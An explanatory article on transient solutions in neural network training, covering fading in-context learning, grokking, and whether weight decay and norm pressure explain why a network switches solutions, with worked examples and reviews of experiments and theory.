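# Removing Weight Decay to Test Whether Weight Norm Explains Transient Neural Network Solutions

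## Transient solutions, weight decay and the removal test

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data. Many different settings of the weights can bring the loss close to zero, and they can solve the task in different ways. For example, one network may store every training answer separately while another computes the answers by a rule. During a very long training run, a network sometimes learns one way of solving the task, performs well with it, and later switches to another on the same kind of data. The first is a **transient solution**, and the one that replaces it is the successor solution.

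Weight size is one proposed explanation for why training would replace a solution that already works. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a solution that needs only small weights might gradually displace one that needs large ones. Researchers can test this explanation by turning weight decay off and seeing whether the early solution stays.

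### Two networks that switch

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input is a sequence of eight pictures with their labels, called the context, followed by a ninth picture, the query, whose label the network must predict. Three of the context pictures show the same character as the query, so the network can find a match and copy its label. Answering from examples in the input in this way, without changing the weights, is called **in-context learning** (ICL). But every character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network could fit the training data equally well by memorizing each character's label and ignoring the context, which is called **in-weights learning** (IWL). ICL emerged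 first, then faded over much longer training as IWL slowly grew, and the training loss kept falling throughout. Chan and colleagues had trained in an identical setting in 2022 but saw only the rise of ICL, because they stopped before it peaked.

The fading also occurs outside this task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it in a range of settings, including some where the network never forms an induction head, the attention mechanism researchers usually credit with in-context learning.

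The other case is **grokking**, a rise in test accuracy that comes long after a network has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, took tables of operations such as division modulo 97, trained small transformers on a random share of the equations and held back the rest. The networks soon answered the training equations almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, accuracy on the held-back equations also climbed to nearly perfect.

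Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out what changes inside such a network. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs in addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours (100 + 20 gives 7). The network first memorizes those pairs. Over many further steps it builds a circuit, a part of its weights that carries out one identifiable computation. This circuit turns each number into an angle and adds the numbers by adding the angles. Because a full turn returns an angle to its starting point, sums wrap around at 113 without a separate step, and the method works on pairs the network has never seen. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the memorized answers disappear from the weights.

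In the picture task, ICL is the transient solution even though it is the more general strategy, since it can handle labels that the network never saw attached to a character. In modular addition, the memorized answers are transient and a general method replaces them. Singh and colleagues describe the fading of ICL as, in a sense, the opposite of grokking. Long training therefore doesn't consistently favor either general solutions or memorization. An explanation based on weight size could in principle cover both cases, because which solution needs the smaller weights may differ from task to task. But supporting that explanation requires showing, for each task, that the later solution has the smaller weights.

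Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer and found that a hybrid strategy replaced it, with very little pure in-weights learning. The network had memorized which label goes with which character, but it could use that memory only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context.

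### Weight norm, L2 penalty and weight decay

The **weight norm** measures how large the weights are overall. Square every weight, add up the squares and take the square root:

$$\|w\| = \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so a network with just two weights, 3 and 4, has norm 5. Doubling every weight doubles the norm. The sum can cover the whole network or a single layer, and the choice matters if different layers implement different solutions. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) add up the squared entries of all three weight matrices in their network.

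An **L2 penalty** adds a charge for large weights to the loss. Instead of the loss $L(w)$ alone, training lowers

$$L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

where λ, the decay strength, sets how heavy the charge is. The gradient of the added term is simply λw, so the larger a weight is, the harder the penalty pushes it toward zero. Under plain gradient descent, one training step with this penalty is

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

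The $w$ on the right is the current list of weights, and the arrow means that the result replaces it. The gradient, $\nabla L(w)$, measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far each step goes. The factor $(1 - \eta\lambda)$ is slightly below one and multiplies every weight, regardless of the data. This multiplication, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, is called **weight decay**.

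Nanda and colleagues used η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which makes the factor 0.999, so weight decay removes 0.1% of every weight at each step. A weight with zero loss gradient would lose about 63% of its size in a thousand steps, so weights can stay large only if the gradient keeps rebuilding them. With λ = 0 the factor is one, and only the gradient step changes the weights.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) write the shrinking factor as 1 − λ, so their λ corresponds to the product ηλ above, and a reader has to check each paper's convention before comparing decay strengths. They also prove that an L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent under plain gradient descent but not under Adam, the optimizer in most of the experiments on transient solutions. Singh and colleagues used an L2 penalty in their whole-network runs on fading ICL, adding squared weights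 to the loss, while Nanda's group used weight decay.

### Norm pressure, and how to test for it

Work on grokking states most clearly the idea that training favors smaller weights. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) start from a property of the usual classification loss. A network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the loss keeps falling as the correct answer's logit rises further above the others, even when the network already gets every training example right. Scaling up the weights is an easy way to widen this gap, but weight decay penalizes large weights. If two circuits both fit the training data and one produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm, Varma's group calls that circuit more efficient. Strengthening it while weakening the other lowers the penalty without reducing accuracy, so training shifts toward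 it. Norm pressure is this push toward solutions that produce the same outputs with smaller weights.

Some made-up numbers show what λ does here. Say the transient solution needs a weight norm of 30 and the successor needs 20, for identical outputs. The penalties are (λ/2) × 900 = 450λ and (λ/2) × 400 = 200λ, so the successor is better by 250λ. If λ is zero, the advantage is zero too, and the quantity that training lowers is the same for both solutions. (The transient solution comes first, on this account, simply because the network learns it faster.)

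Nanda and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. The sum of squared weights fell while the general circuit was forming and dropped sharply during cleanup. But a falling norm could also be a by-product of a switch that has some other cause. Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention.

The **removal test** therefore repeats the training run with λ set to zero and everything else unchanged. If weight decay was driving the switch from the transient solution to its successor, the transient solution should now persist. Under the same hypothesis, lowering λ without removing it should delay the switch. If the successor still takes over when λ is zero, weight decay was not necessary for the switch, but the loss and the optimizer may still put some pressure on the norm.

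The word "persists" needs care because training runs are finite. ICL looked persistent in Chan's 2022 runs until Singh's group trained for longer. A solution that survives to the end of a run without weight decay may be permanent, or it may be fading too slowly for the experimenter to notice.

### How to tell which solution a network is using

Training accuracy is no help, since both solutions get the training data right. Experimenters need inputs on which the two give different answers.

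To measure ICL, Singh and colleagues showed the network pictures of two familiar characters and randomly labeled one 0 and the other 1 in each sequence. Memorized labels don't help here, so a network can beat the 50% chance level only by looking up the pairing in the context. To measure IWL, they kept the training labels but left the query's character out of the context, so the answer had to come from the weights.

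They also tried a stricter version in which the two strategies give different answers. Suppose the network has always seen character X with label 23 and character Y with label 24. The test sequence pairs X with 24 and Y with 23, then asks for the label of X. An answer of 24 comes from the context, and an answer of 23 comes from memory. ICL faded sooner on this test than on the 0-or-1 version. Later two-layer experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest why. For a long stretch of training, the network could still do ICL when the labels were new, but its answers on swapped labels were already shifting toward memory. The 0-or-1 test measures whether ICL is still present, while the swapped-label test measures whether it is still dominant, so the two can put the end of ICL at quite different points in the same run.

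Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, test ICL by randomly assigning the two training labels to items the network has not seen. Only the context can supply the correct label, so this tests whether ICL is present.

In grokking studies, held-out accuracy is used to tell memorization from a general solution. Nanda and colleagues tested their networks on every pair of numbers not used for training. A network that had only memorized the training sums should do about as badly as guessing on those pairs, while one that uses the angle-adding circuit should get them right. The accuracy threshold for grokking is a convention. Truong and colleagues date grokking from the first step with at least 90% test accuracy, whereas *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) counts a run as grokking only if it reaches 98% and stays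 there for three evaluations in a row.

Held-out accuracy also lags behind the formation of the general solution. Nanda's group removed the angle-adding circuit's contribution from the network's outputs and measured how well the remainder fitted the training data, which tracks how much the network relies on memorized answers. By this measure, this general circuit was in place well before test accuracy jumped. A network that fails on held-out pairs may therefore already contain much of the successor solution.

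### Opposite answers

With these tools, the removal test looks easy to run. Several groups have run it or something close to it and have gotten conflicting results.

The standard training runs of Singh and colleagues had no L2 penalty, so they were already removal tests, and in-context learning (ICL) still faded in them. Adding a moderate penalty made ICL last, which is the opposite of what one would expect if weight decay caused the fading. But Nguyen and Reddy found that ICL faded in a one-layer attention network when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the rest, and in their theory, regularization causes the fading.

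Results for grokking are also mixed. The networks of Nanda and colleagues never got past memorization without weight decay or some other regularization. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also report that runs without decay failed to generalize on modular arithmetic. These results fit norm pressure. But in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) got networks to grok with zero weight decay, while the weight norm was growing, once they had prevented a rounding error in the loss calculation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) likewise describes a network that groks without decay as its norm keeps rising. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a minority of the runs at zero decay grokked, although all of them used the same task and settings.

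The conflict dates from the first study, in which Power and colleagues found that weight decay improved generalization more than any other change they tried. But their best-known graph shows a network suddenly mastering modular division without weight decay.

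## What a norm-pressure explanation has to claim

A norm-pressure explanation doesn't always predict that the transient solution survives without weight decay. The prediction depends on how the two solutions differ in training loss and weight norm. So the division graph from Power and colleagues and ICL that fades with no penalty aren't necessarily counterexamples, even though they look like them.

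### Comparing two solutions

Write θ for the full list of a network's weights and J for the loss with the L2 penalty included:

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Let A be the transient solution and B its successor, with training losses $L_A$ and $L_B$. Subtracting B's total from A's gives

$$J_A - J_B = (L_A - L_B) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|^2 - \|B\|^2\right)$$

B has the lower total when this difference is positive, that is, when

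$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|A\|^2 - \|B\|^2\right) > L_B - L_A$$

The left side is the penalty that B saves, and the right side is the extra loss that B costs. If B has the larger norm, the left side is negative and more decay only makes B worse. So decay can tip the balance toward B only if B has the smaller norm, and the saving then has to exceed B's extra loss. (If B also has the lower loss, it wins at λ = 0 and never needed the help.)

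The two totals are equal at a critical decay strength:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{2\,(L_B - L_A)}{\|A\|^2 - \|B\|^2}$$

Two solutions have equal regularized loss at a critical L2 strength, which is positive only when the solution with the smaller norm has the higher unregularized loss. Above that strength, the solution with the smaller norm has the lower regularized loss. *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (2025) describes this crossover between minima in deep networks.

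Decay can work against a switch, as a made-up example shows. Suppose A has loss 0.010 and squared norm 400, while B has loss 0.002 and squared norm 900. At λ = 0.0001, the totals are 0.030 for A and 0.047 for B, so A has the lower total. At λ = 0, only the losses count, so B has the lower total, and removing decay causes the switch from A to B. The crossover is at λ* = 2 × 0.008 / 500 = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, where both totals are 0.0164.

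In Singh and colleagues' picture task, ICL fades without a penalty and lasts with a moderate one. They infer from this that ICL is the solution with the lower norm, but they don't compare measured norms. Their conclusion therefore can't also serve as independent evidence that norm explains the penalty's effect.

The table covers every combination. Each cell gives the solution with the lower J, then the prediction for the removal test. The predictions assume that training can reach whichever solution has the lower J.

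| | B has the smaller norm | Equal norms | B has the larger norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B has the lower loss** | B at every λ. The switch still happens at λ = 0. | B at every λ. The switch still happens at λ = 0. | B below λ*, A above it. Removal allows a switch that strong decay blocks. |
| **Equal losses** | B at any λ above zero. Removal leaves a tie, so A persists. | A tie at every λ. Removal changes nothing. | A at any λ above zero. Removal leaves a tie, so A persists. |
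| **B has the higher loss** | B above λ*, A below it. Removal makes A persist. | A at every λ. No switch with or without decay. | A at every λ. No switch with or without decay. |

Just two of the nine cells describe a switch that happens only because of weight decay. In both, B has a smaller norm than A and a loss no lower than A's. Fading ICL seems to belong in the top right cell, since the training loss keeps falling as ICL disappears.

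*To grok or not to grok* (2023) describes a switch that probably belongs in the bottom left. The networks trained on data with some wrong labels. Without regularization, large enough networks memorized the wrong labels and still generalized almost perfectly to test data. With weight decay, they stopped fitting the wrong labels and predicted the true ones for those examples. No longer fitting the wrong labels raises the training loss, so something else has to offset the increase, and a smaller weight penalty is the obvious candidate.

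Throughout this comparison, J is only a guide to what training lowers, because many grokking experiments use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay in place of an L2 penalty.

### Why norm per logit matters

So far each solution has had a single loss and a single norm. Under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, neither is fixed, because larger logits keep lowering the loss. Take an example with 113 possible answers, where the correct logit leads each of the others by m. The loss is

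$$\log\left(1 + 112\,e^{-m}\right)$$

which is about 0.0051 at a lead of 10 and 0.0007 at a lead of 12. It never reaches zero. Each solution is therefore a whole family of networks, ranging from small weights with low-confidence answers to large weights with high-confidence ones. A fair comparison asks how much norm each solution needs to produce the same logits.

In a network with κ layers, no bias terms and ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by $c^\kappa$. A solution that needs norm P for a lead of one therefore needs $P\,m^{1/\kappa}$ for a lead of m. Suppose κ is 2, and P is 6 for A and 4 for B. At a lead of 9, A has norm 18 and B has norm 12, so B is more efficient. But if the network switches from A to B at that lead and then trains until its lead is 25, its norm will be 20, which is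 higher than the 18 it had before the switch.

*When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that generalize on modular arithmetic without weight decay while their norm rises continuously. The paper correctly concludes from this that grokking does not require a falling norm. It also presents the result as a challenge to circuit efficiency, but a rising norm doesn't show that the general solution needs more norm for the same logits, because the logits may have grown too.

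In *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?*, Truong (2026) separated the effect of weight norm from that of logit size by holding a network's total norm fixed and dividing its logits by a constant before computing the loss. Raising the norm by 15% made grokking take about 3.4 times as long. Restoring the logits to their original size while keeping the norm raised removed 83% of the added delay for addition modulo 59 and 89% for modulo 97. Under squared error, where the targets fix the size of the outputs, the norm had about half the effect and did not act through the logits. These results concern the speed of the switch and don't show which solution the network ends up with. Still, they suggest that under cross-entropy a norm measurement means little without the corresponding logits.

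### The circuit-efficiency theory

Varma and colleagues attribute grokking to a general circuit that is more efficient than the memorizing one but slower to learn. Once training accuracy is perfect, the loss pushes each circuit toward larger logits and weight decay pulls it toward smaller weights, until the two balance. The general circuit gets a stronger push and a weaker pull because it is more efficient, so weight norm shifts to it as it forms. Held-out accuracy rises once the general circuit dominates the logits.

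Whether the memorizing circuit disappears completely depends on how norm grows with the logits. The theory models each circuit with its own weights, so squared norms add, and uses the same scaling exponent κ as above. J is lowest with all the weight on the most efficient circuit if κ is 2 or more, and with some weight on every circuit if κ is below 2. For κ = 1.2 and a memorizing circuit that needs twice the norm, the formula gives the general circuit eight times the weight of the memorizing one.

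Varma's group tested the logic in a simulation with those values. They hard-coded two lookup tables, a general one that was correct on all the data and another that was correct only on the training data, and let gradient descent set the strength of each. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, they got the usual grokking curves. When they made it less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables were equally quick to learn, test loss fell immediately. A general solution that is more efficient but slower to learn is therefore enough to produce grokking in the simulation, though real networks could still grok for some other reason.

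The theory also has to explain why memorization should require more norm than generalization. When an example is added to the training set, a network that already predicts it correctly doesn't have to change, but one that doesn't must increase its norm to fit it. A general circuit predicts every new example correctly, so the norm it needs stays constant as the dataset grows, while a memorizing circuit almost never does, so its norm per logit keeps rising. Memorization should need less norm than generalization for a handful of examples, and the two should need the same amount at some critical dataset size. The theory predicts that the network will grok above that size and stay with memorization below it.

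The critical size doesn't depend on the decay strength λ, because both circuits need the same norm for the same logits at that size and λ multiplies both penalties equally. In the table's terms, circuits with equal logits have equal losses, so any positive λ gives the same winner and only λ = 0 gives a tie. Unlike the examples with a critical λ, circuit efficiency therefore predicts that weakening decay should slow the switch without changing its outcome, as long as some decay remains.

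The group ran several tests of this on one-layer transformers, mostly with addition modulo 113. To measure efficiency, they needed networks containing only one kind of circuit. They trained some networks on random labels, which forced them to memorize. For the general circuit, they used large training sets and kept networks in which that circuit accounted for over 95% of the size of the logits. They varied the decay strength, dataset size and random starting weights, then compared weight norms at matched logits. As predicted, the norm rose with dataset size for memorizing networks and stayed flat for general ones. But the scatter was wide, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the general ones.

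The theory also implies that grokking can run backwards. If a network that has generalized continues training on a subset below the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient solution and should take over. Varma's group tested this by training networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalized, then continuing on a small subset. As predicted, held-out accuracy fell from near perfect to near zero as the subset shrank past a narrow range of sizes. The curves for different decay strengths almost coincided. The group calls this ungrokking and also found it on other modular-arithmetic and symmetric-group tasks. In most of these tasks, the transition point didn't depend on decay strength.

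A final experiment looked for networks that only partly generalize, with the two circuits evenly matched. At least six of 200 runs near the critical size ended with middling test accuracy. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it, so the result is weaker evidence for it.

Ungrokking is the most persuasive of these results. On the small subset, the network went back to memorizing, whereas weight decay should have protected the general circuit if it simply favored general solutions. The theory predicted both this reversal and its independence from λ. Varma's group also suggests that efficiency explains why ICL survives under an L2 penalty, since ICL is the more general strategy there, but supporting this still requires measuring a norm gap between ICL and the strategy that replaces it.

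### What a strict account needs

A strict norm-pressure account says that weight decay causes the network to leave the transient solution. To support it for a particular task, an experimenter has to establish that:

- the successor needs a smaller norm than the transient solution for the same logits, by measurement and not by inference from the switch itself;
- the switch stops when λ is zero;
- the timing of the switch depends on λ when λ is positive;
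- decay can push the network from one solution to the other along a path that training can follow.

In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on several of these claims from a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. At λ = 1, the squared norm was about 3,900 when the network had memorized the training data and about 300 after it grokked. The difference is large and in the direction the explanation predicts, although the comparison doesn't hold the logits fixed.

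They also derive a formula for the delay. Decay removes a constant fraction of each weight per step, so the time it takes to shrink from one norm to another depends on the ratio between them:

$$\text{delay} \propto \frac{1}{\eta\lambda}\,\log\frac{\|\theta_{\text{mem}}\|^2}{\|\theta_{\text{post}}\|^2}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the two norms are those at memorization and after grokking. The group tried eight decay strengths with ten runs each. All the runs between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1 grokked, and over that range the average grokking step fell about sixfold, from 12,700 to 2,100, where a pure 1/λ law would give a tenfold drop. The group attributes the difference to the norms, because stronger decay also lowers the norm at which the network memorizes.

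At λ = 0.01 and below, no run grokked within 15,000 steps. Truong and colleagues interpret this as decay too weak to create a norm gap, but their own fit suggests that the networks may well have been on their way to grokking when training stopped. The fit puts the grokking step at roughly 1,200 divided by λ, which for λ = 0.01 is about 120,000 steps, eight times the length of those runs.

The same paper cites sparse parity, a task where generalization was not delayed, as further confirmation. The label in this task depends on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. In all 15 runs, the network generalized by the time it fitted the training data. The squared norm then rose from between 110 and 140 to between 200 and 230. This fits the theory but supports it only weakly, because there was no transient solution to compare with a successor.

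A norm-pressure explanation does not have to claim that the switch happens at one particular norm. Some accounts of grokking propose such a threshold, but *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong et al.) found that networks grok at whatever norm they are held at, but later at higher norms.

### Why a lower J is not enough

Gradient descent moves downhill from wherever the network is. If J rises in every direction around one solution, training stays there, even if another solution has a much lower J.

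A network with three weights in a chain is enough to show this. Let all three equal w, so that an input of 1 gives an output of w³, and let the target be 1:

$$J(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - w^3\right)^2 + \frac{3\lambda}{2}\,w^2$$

At λ = 0.1 the best solution is near w = 0.96, where J is about 0.14. At w = 0 the output is zero and J is 0.5. But a network that starts with w between 0 and 0.1 shrinks to zero and stays there, because for small w the penalty's pull toward zero is proportional to w, while the loss's push away from zero is only proportional to w².

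This behavior is typical of deep linear networks, which stack layers with no nonlinear step between them. *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that with two or more hidden layers, the best solution changes abruptly at some decay strength λ. It relates the size of the jump to the random noise a network needs to move from a local minimum to the global one. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) adds that without noise, a network that settles in a local minimum never leaves it. So the network's history can matter as much as λ.

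*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses this trapping as a rival explanation of grokking, in which the delay is how long noise takes to knock the network out of the first solution. But Truong notes that small networks also grok when every step uses the whole training set, which removes the noise from random sampling.

Training history also affects the outcome in Varma's experiments. Starting from random weights, one network needed about 2,000 training examples to end at roughly 70% test accuracy. Networks that had already grokked kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. A single critical dataset size can't explain both results, and Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified. They also found that on small datasets, networks starting from the general circuit reached a lower training loss than networks starting from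 random weights, which had therefore missed a better solution.

Weight decay has a usable path between two solutions when both belong to one connected set of weights that all fit the training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a model that computes a weighted sum of three inputs and trains on a single example, in which every input is 1 and the target is 3. Any three weights that add up to 3 fit this example. If training first arrives at (3, 0, 0), with squared norm 9, decay then moves the weights in a straight line to about (1, 1, 1), with squared norm 3. This second solution adds any three numbers correctly. The model fits its training example all along the line, so the training loss never has to rise. Without decay (λ = 0), the weights would stay at (3, 0, 0). *The Geometry of Grokking* argues that larger networks behave similarly after memorization, moving in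 whichever direction lowers the norm fastest while the training loss stays at zero.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a version of this for small λ. Training first fits the data, following nearly the same course as it would without decay. After a time of about 1/λ, the weights start to drift through the set of solutions toward lower norm. The paper tests this prediction on a model that fills in a 20 × 20 matrix from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. The model fitted the known entries by about time 1 but recovered the missing ones only by about time 10,000, as its norm fell.

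The drift in this proof can end at a local minimum of the norm, so it may not find the solution with the smallest norm overall. The proof also assumes that training without decay settles at finite weights. This rules out classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits up. The usual versions of both the grokking and the ICL experiments are tasks of this kind.

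The proof also shows that a very small λ is a poor substitute for zero, because the drift eventually happens at any positive λ but never starts at zero. With unlimited training time, lowering λ from 0.001 to zero can change the final solution, even if lowering it from 1 to 0.001 only delays the drift.

### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

People who say that weight decay "causes" a switch can mean at least three things, and they need different experiments.

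The removal test checks whether decay is *necessary*, meaning that the switch never happens without it. Even if removing decay stops the switch, something else may also be able to drive it. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) trained networks on addition modulo 97 and replaced weight decay with other penalties, including one on the sum of the absolute weights and one on the nuclear norm, which favors low-rank matrices. Both produced grokking, and with the absolute-weight penalty the ordinary weight norm grew as the network generalized. The delay shrank as the penalty got stronger, as it does with weight decay. So a delay that depends on λ shows that decay contributes to the switch, but not that the successor needs a small weight norm.

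Decay is *sufficient* if adding it to a setup where the transient solution would otherwise last makes the network switch. It may be sufficient only within a range of strengths. In the eight-strength experiment by Truong and colleagues, only three of ten runs grokked at λ = 2 and none did at λ = 5. When they replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent at λ = 1, the weights shrank almost to zero before the network had memorized anything. The comparison of A and B leaves out the all-zero network, which has no penalty and the same loss as guessing, about 4.7 for 113 possible answers. In the earlier example, where A has loss 0.010 and squared norm 400, the all-zero network has a lower total of loss and penalty than A once λ exceeds about 0.024.

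Finally, decay may only *change the speed* of a switch that would happen anyway. Varma and colleagues lean toward this view for grokking without decay. They suspect that the optimizer exerts some implicit norm pressure of its own, and that the speed of the switch depends on the sum of the two. A simple formula for that idea is

$$T = \frac{c}{\lambda + \mu}$$

where T is the delay, μ is the strength of everything other than decay that pushes the same way, and c is a constant. With made-up values of c = 1,200 and μ = 0.001, the delay is about 1,200 steps at λ = 1 and 12,000 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0 it is 1.2 million. An experimenter who stops after 100,000 steps would conclude that the transient solution persists and that decay is necessary, and would be wrong.

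Under this formula, 1/T is linear in λ and equals μ/c at λ = 0, so several runs at small positive λ can be used to estimate μ/c. If it is zero, decay alone drives the switch. If it is positive, the switch should also happen without decay, at T = c/μ. The estimate is only approximate, because the norm gap itself changes with λ, but it indicates how long a run without decay must last before the solution's persistence counts as evidence.

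## What setting weight decay to zero leaves in place and what else it changes

In the formula T = c/(λ + μ), μ stands for any push that remains when λ is zero. In networks trained with cross-entropy, part of that push comes from the loss. The formula also assumes that removing weight decay changes nothing else, but in many networks removing it also slows learning. So if a transient solution persists when λ is zero, that doesn't show that norm pressure removed it when decay was on.

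### The loss still favors efficient solutions

Cross-entropy keeps falling as a fitted network's logits grow, but at the same weight norm it is lower for some solutions than for others. In the earlier two-layer example, the transient solution A reaches a lead of one at a norm of 6, and its successor B reaches it at 4. At a norm of 24, A's lead is (24/6)² = 16 and B's is (24/4)² = 36, which makes B's loss nearly 500 million times smaller.

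Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent responds to this difference without any penalty. They track the normalized margin,

$$\bar\gamma = \frac{q_{\min}}{\|\theta\|^{L}}$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the correct answer's smallest lead over its closest rival on any training example, and L is here the number of layers, not the loss. A solution that needs norm P for a lead of one has a normalized margin of $1/P^L$, so 1/36 for A and 1/16 for B. The largest normalized margin therefore belongs to the solution with the smallest norm per logit.

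The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, whose outputs scale as a fixed power of the weights, like the earlier ReLU networks without bias terms. It also assumes small enough steps and a training loss low enough to guarantee that every example is classified correctly. For the average logistic loss over n examples, *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021) gives this threshold as (ln 2)/n. Once the loss is below the threshold, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never falls, while the loss goes to zero and the norm to infinity. The raw norm can therefore grow forever while training moves toward solutions that need less norm to produce logits of a given size. This preference is called an implicit bias because it comes from the optimizer and the loss, with no explicit penalty.

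For a linear classifier on separable data, the weights at λ = 0 end up pointing in the same direction as the best weights under an L2 penalty whose strength shrinks to zero, so both give the same final classifier. For deep networks, Lyu and Li show only that the weights approach a KKT point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin but may not achieve it. A network could therefore settle at a KKT point that belongs to the transient solution.

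The theorem rules out a switch to a solution with a lower smoothed margin after the network has fitted its data. If such a switch occurs at λ = 0, the training setup must violate one of the theorem's conditions, for example by using noisy gradients, large steps, Adam, or a non-homogeneous architecture such as a transformer with softmax attention.

### How slowly this pressure acts

The gradient shrinks along with the loss, so the pressure weakens as training succeeds. Lyu and Li's growth rates imply that the lead increases roughly as the logarithm of training time. Going from a lead of 10 to a lead of 20 takes about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as long as reaching 10. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Its normalized margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 epochs (passes through the data) at a fixed learning rate, and reached about 0.0012 when they raised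 the learning rate as the loss fell.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, worked out how long the switch takes with a small decay strength. They start the weights at α times some fixed direction, with α large, and arrange for the initial outputs to be zero. Because the weights are so large, tiny relative changes are enough to fit the training data. During this phase the network acts as a kernel classifier, which is in effect a linear model on features fixed at the start. Meanwhile, decay shrinks the weights to about $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ with almost no change in direction. They reach ordinary size when this equals one:

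$$t = \frac{\log\alpha}{\lambda}$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Slightly before this time, the network is still a kernel classifier. Slightly after it, the network reaches a KKT direction of the margin problem. The proof assumes a smooth homogeneous network, a small λ tied to α, infinitely small steps, and initial features that can separate the training data. (Smoothness strictly excludes ReLU, although the group's main experiment uses it.)

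The late solution isn't always the better one. In the same study, a simple network trained on two classes separated by a wide Euclidean margin reached 100% test accuracy, then fell to nearly 50%. The group calls this drop misgrokking. It happened because the late phase of training favored rules that use few inputs, and the true rule used many.

The paper's main experiment trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, using full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.002 and weight decay λ = 10⁻⁴. The network fitted the training data within a million steps, but test accuracy didn't jump until around 10 million steps. That is about twice the weight decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), which is 5 million steps here.

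With λ set to zero, test accuracy still rose from about 0% to 100%, but between times $10^{100}$ and $10^{10,000}$. The experiment reached those times by dividing the learning rate by the loss, so that the steps grew as the loss shrank. At a fixed learning rate, the experiment could not feasibly run long enough to show the change. Weight decay is therefore not mathematically necessary for this switch, but an ordinary removal test would make it appear necessary. Prieto and colleagues showed that rounding errors in the softmax can also stop learning much earlier in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

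Some pressures that remain at λ = 0 are unrelated to weight norm. Lyu and colleagues also discuss adding random noise to the labels during training, which moves a network toward flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. In a simple model with squared error, this produces grokking without weight decay over a number of steps proportional to 1/η².

### What is known for Adam

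These results are for gradient descent, while most experiments on transient solutions use Adam. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that, for linear logistic regression under a general class of learning-rate schedules, Adam approaches the classifier with the largest margin relative to the ℓ∞ norm, which is the size of the largest weight. Adam can therefore favor a different solution than gradient descent does. Suppose the weight pairs (1, 1) and (1.2, 0) both give a margin of one. Gradient descent favors the second pair because its ordinary norm is smaller (1.2 versus 1.41), while Adam favors the first because its largest weight is smaller (1 versus 1.2).

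Even this depends on how the data is batched. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, taking one example per step, ends up with the ordinary maximum-margin classifier.

*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) finds that the learning-rate schedule also matters for deep networks. Adam has the ℓ∞ preference when the learning rate falls steeply during training. For deep linear networks with more than two layers trained at a constant rate, the paper proves that no fixed norm describes what Adam favors in every run. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its past size. At a constant rate, the loss falls so quickly that large early gradients keep dominating this average, so the relative scaling across weights stops changing. Adam then maximizes a margin relative to a weighted norm, in which weights with large early gradients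 count more. The weighting, and therefore the final solution, depends on the random starting point.

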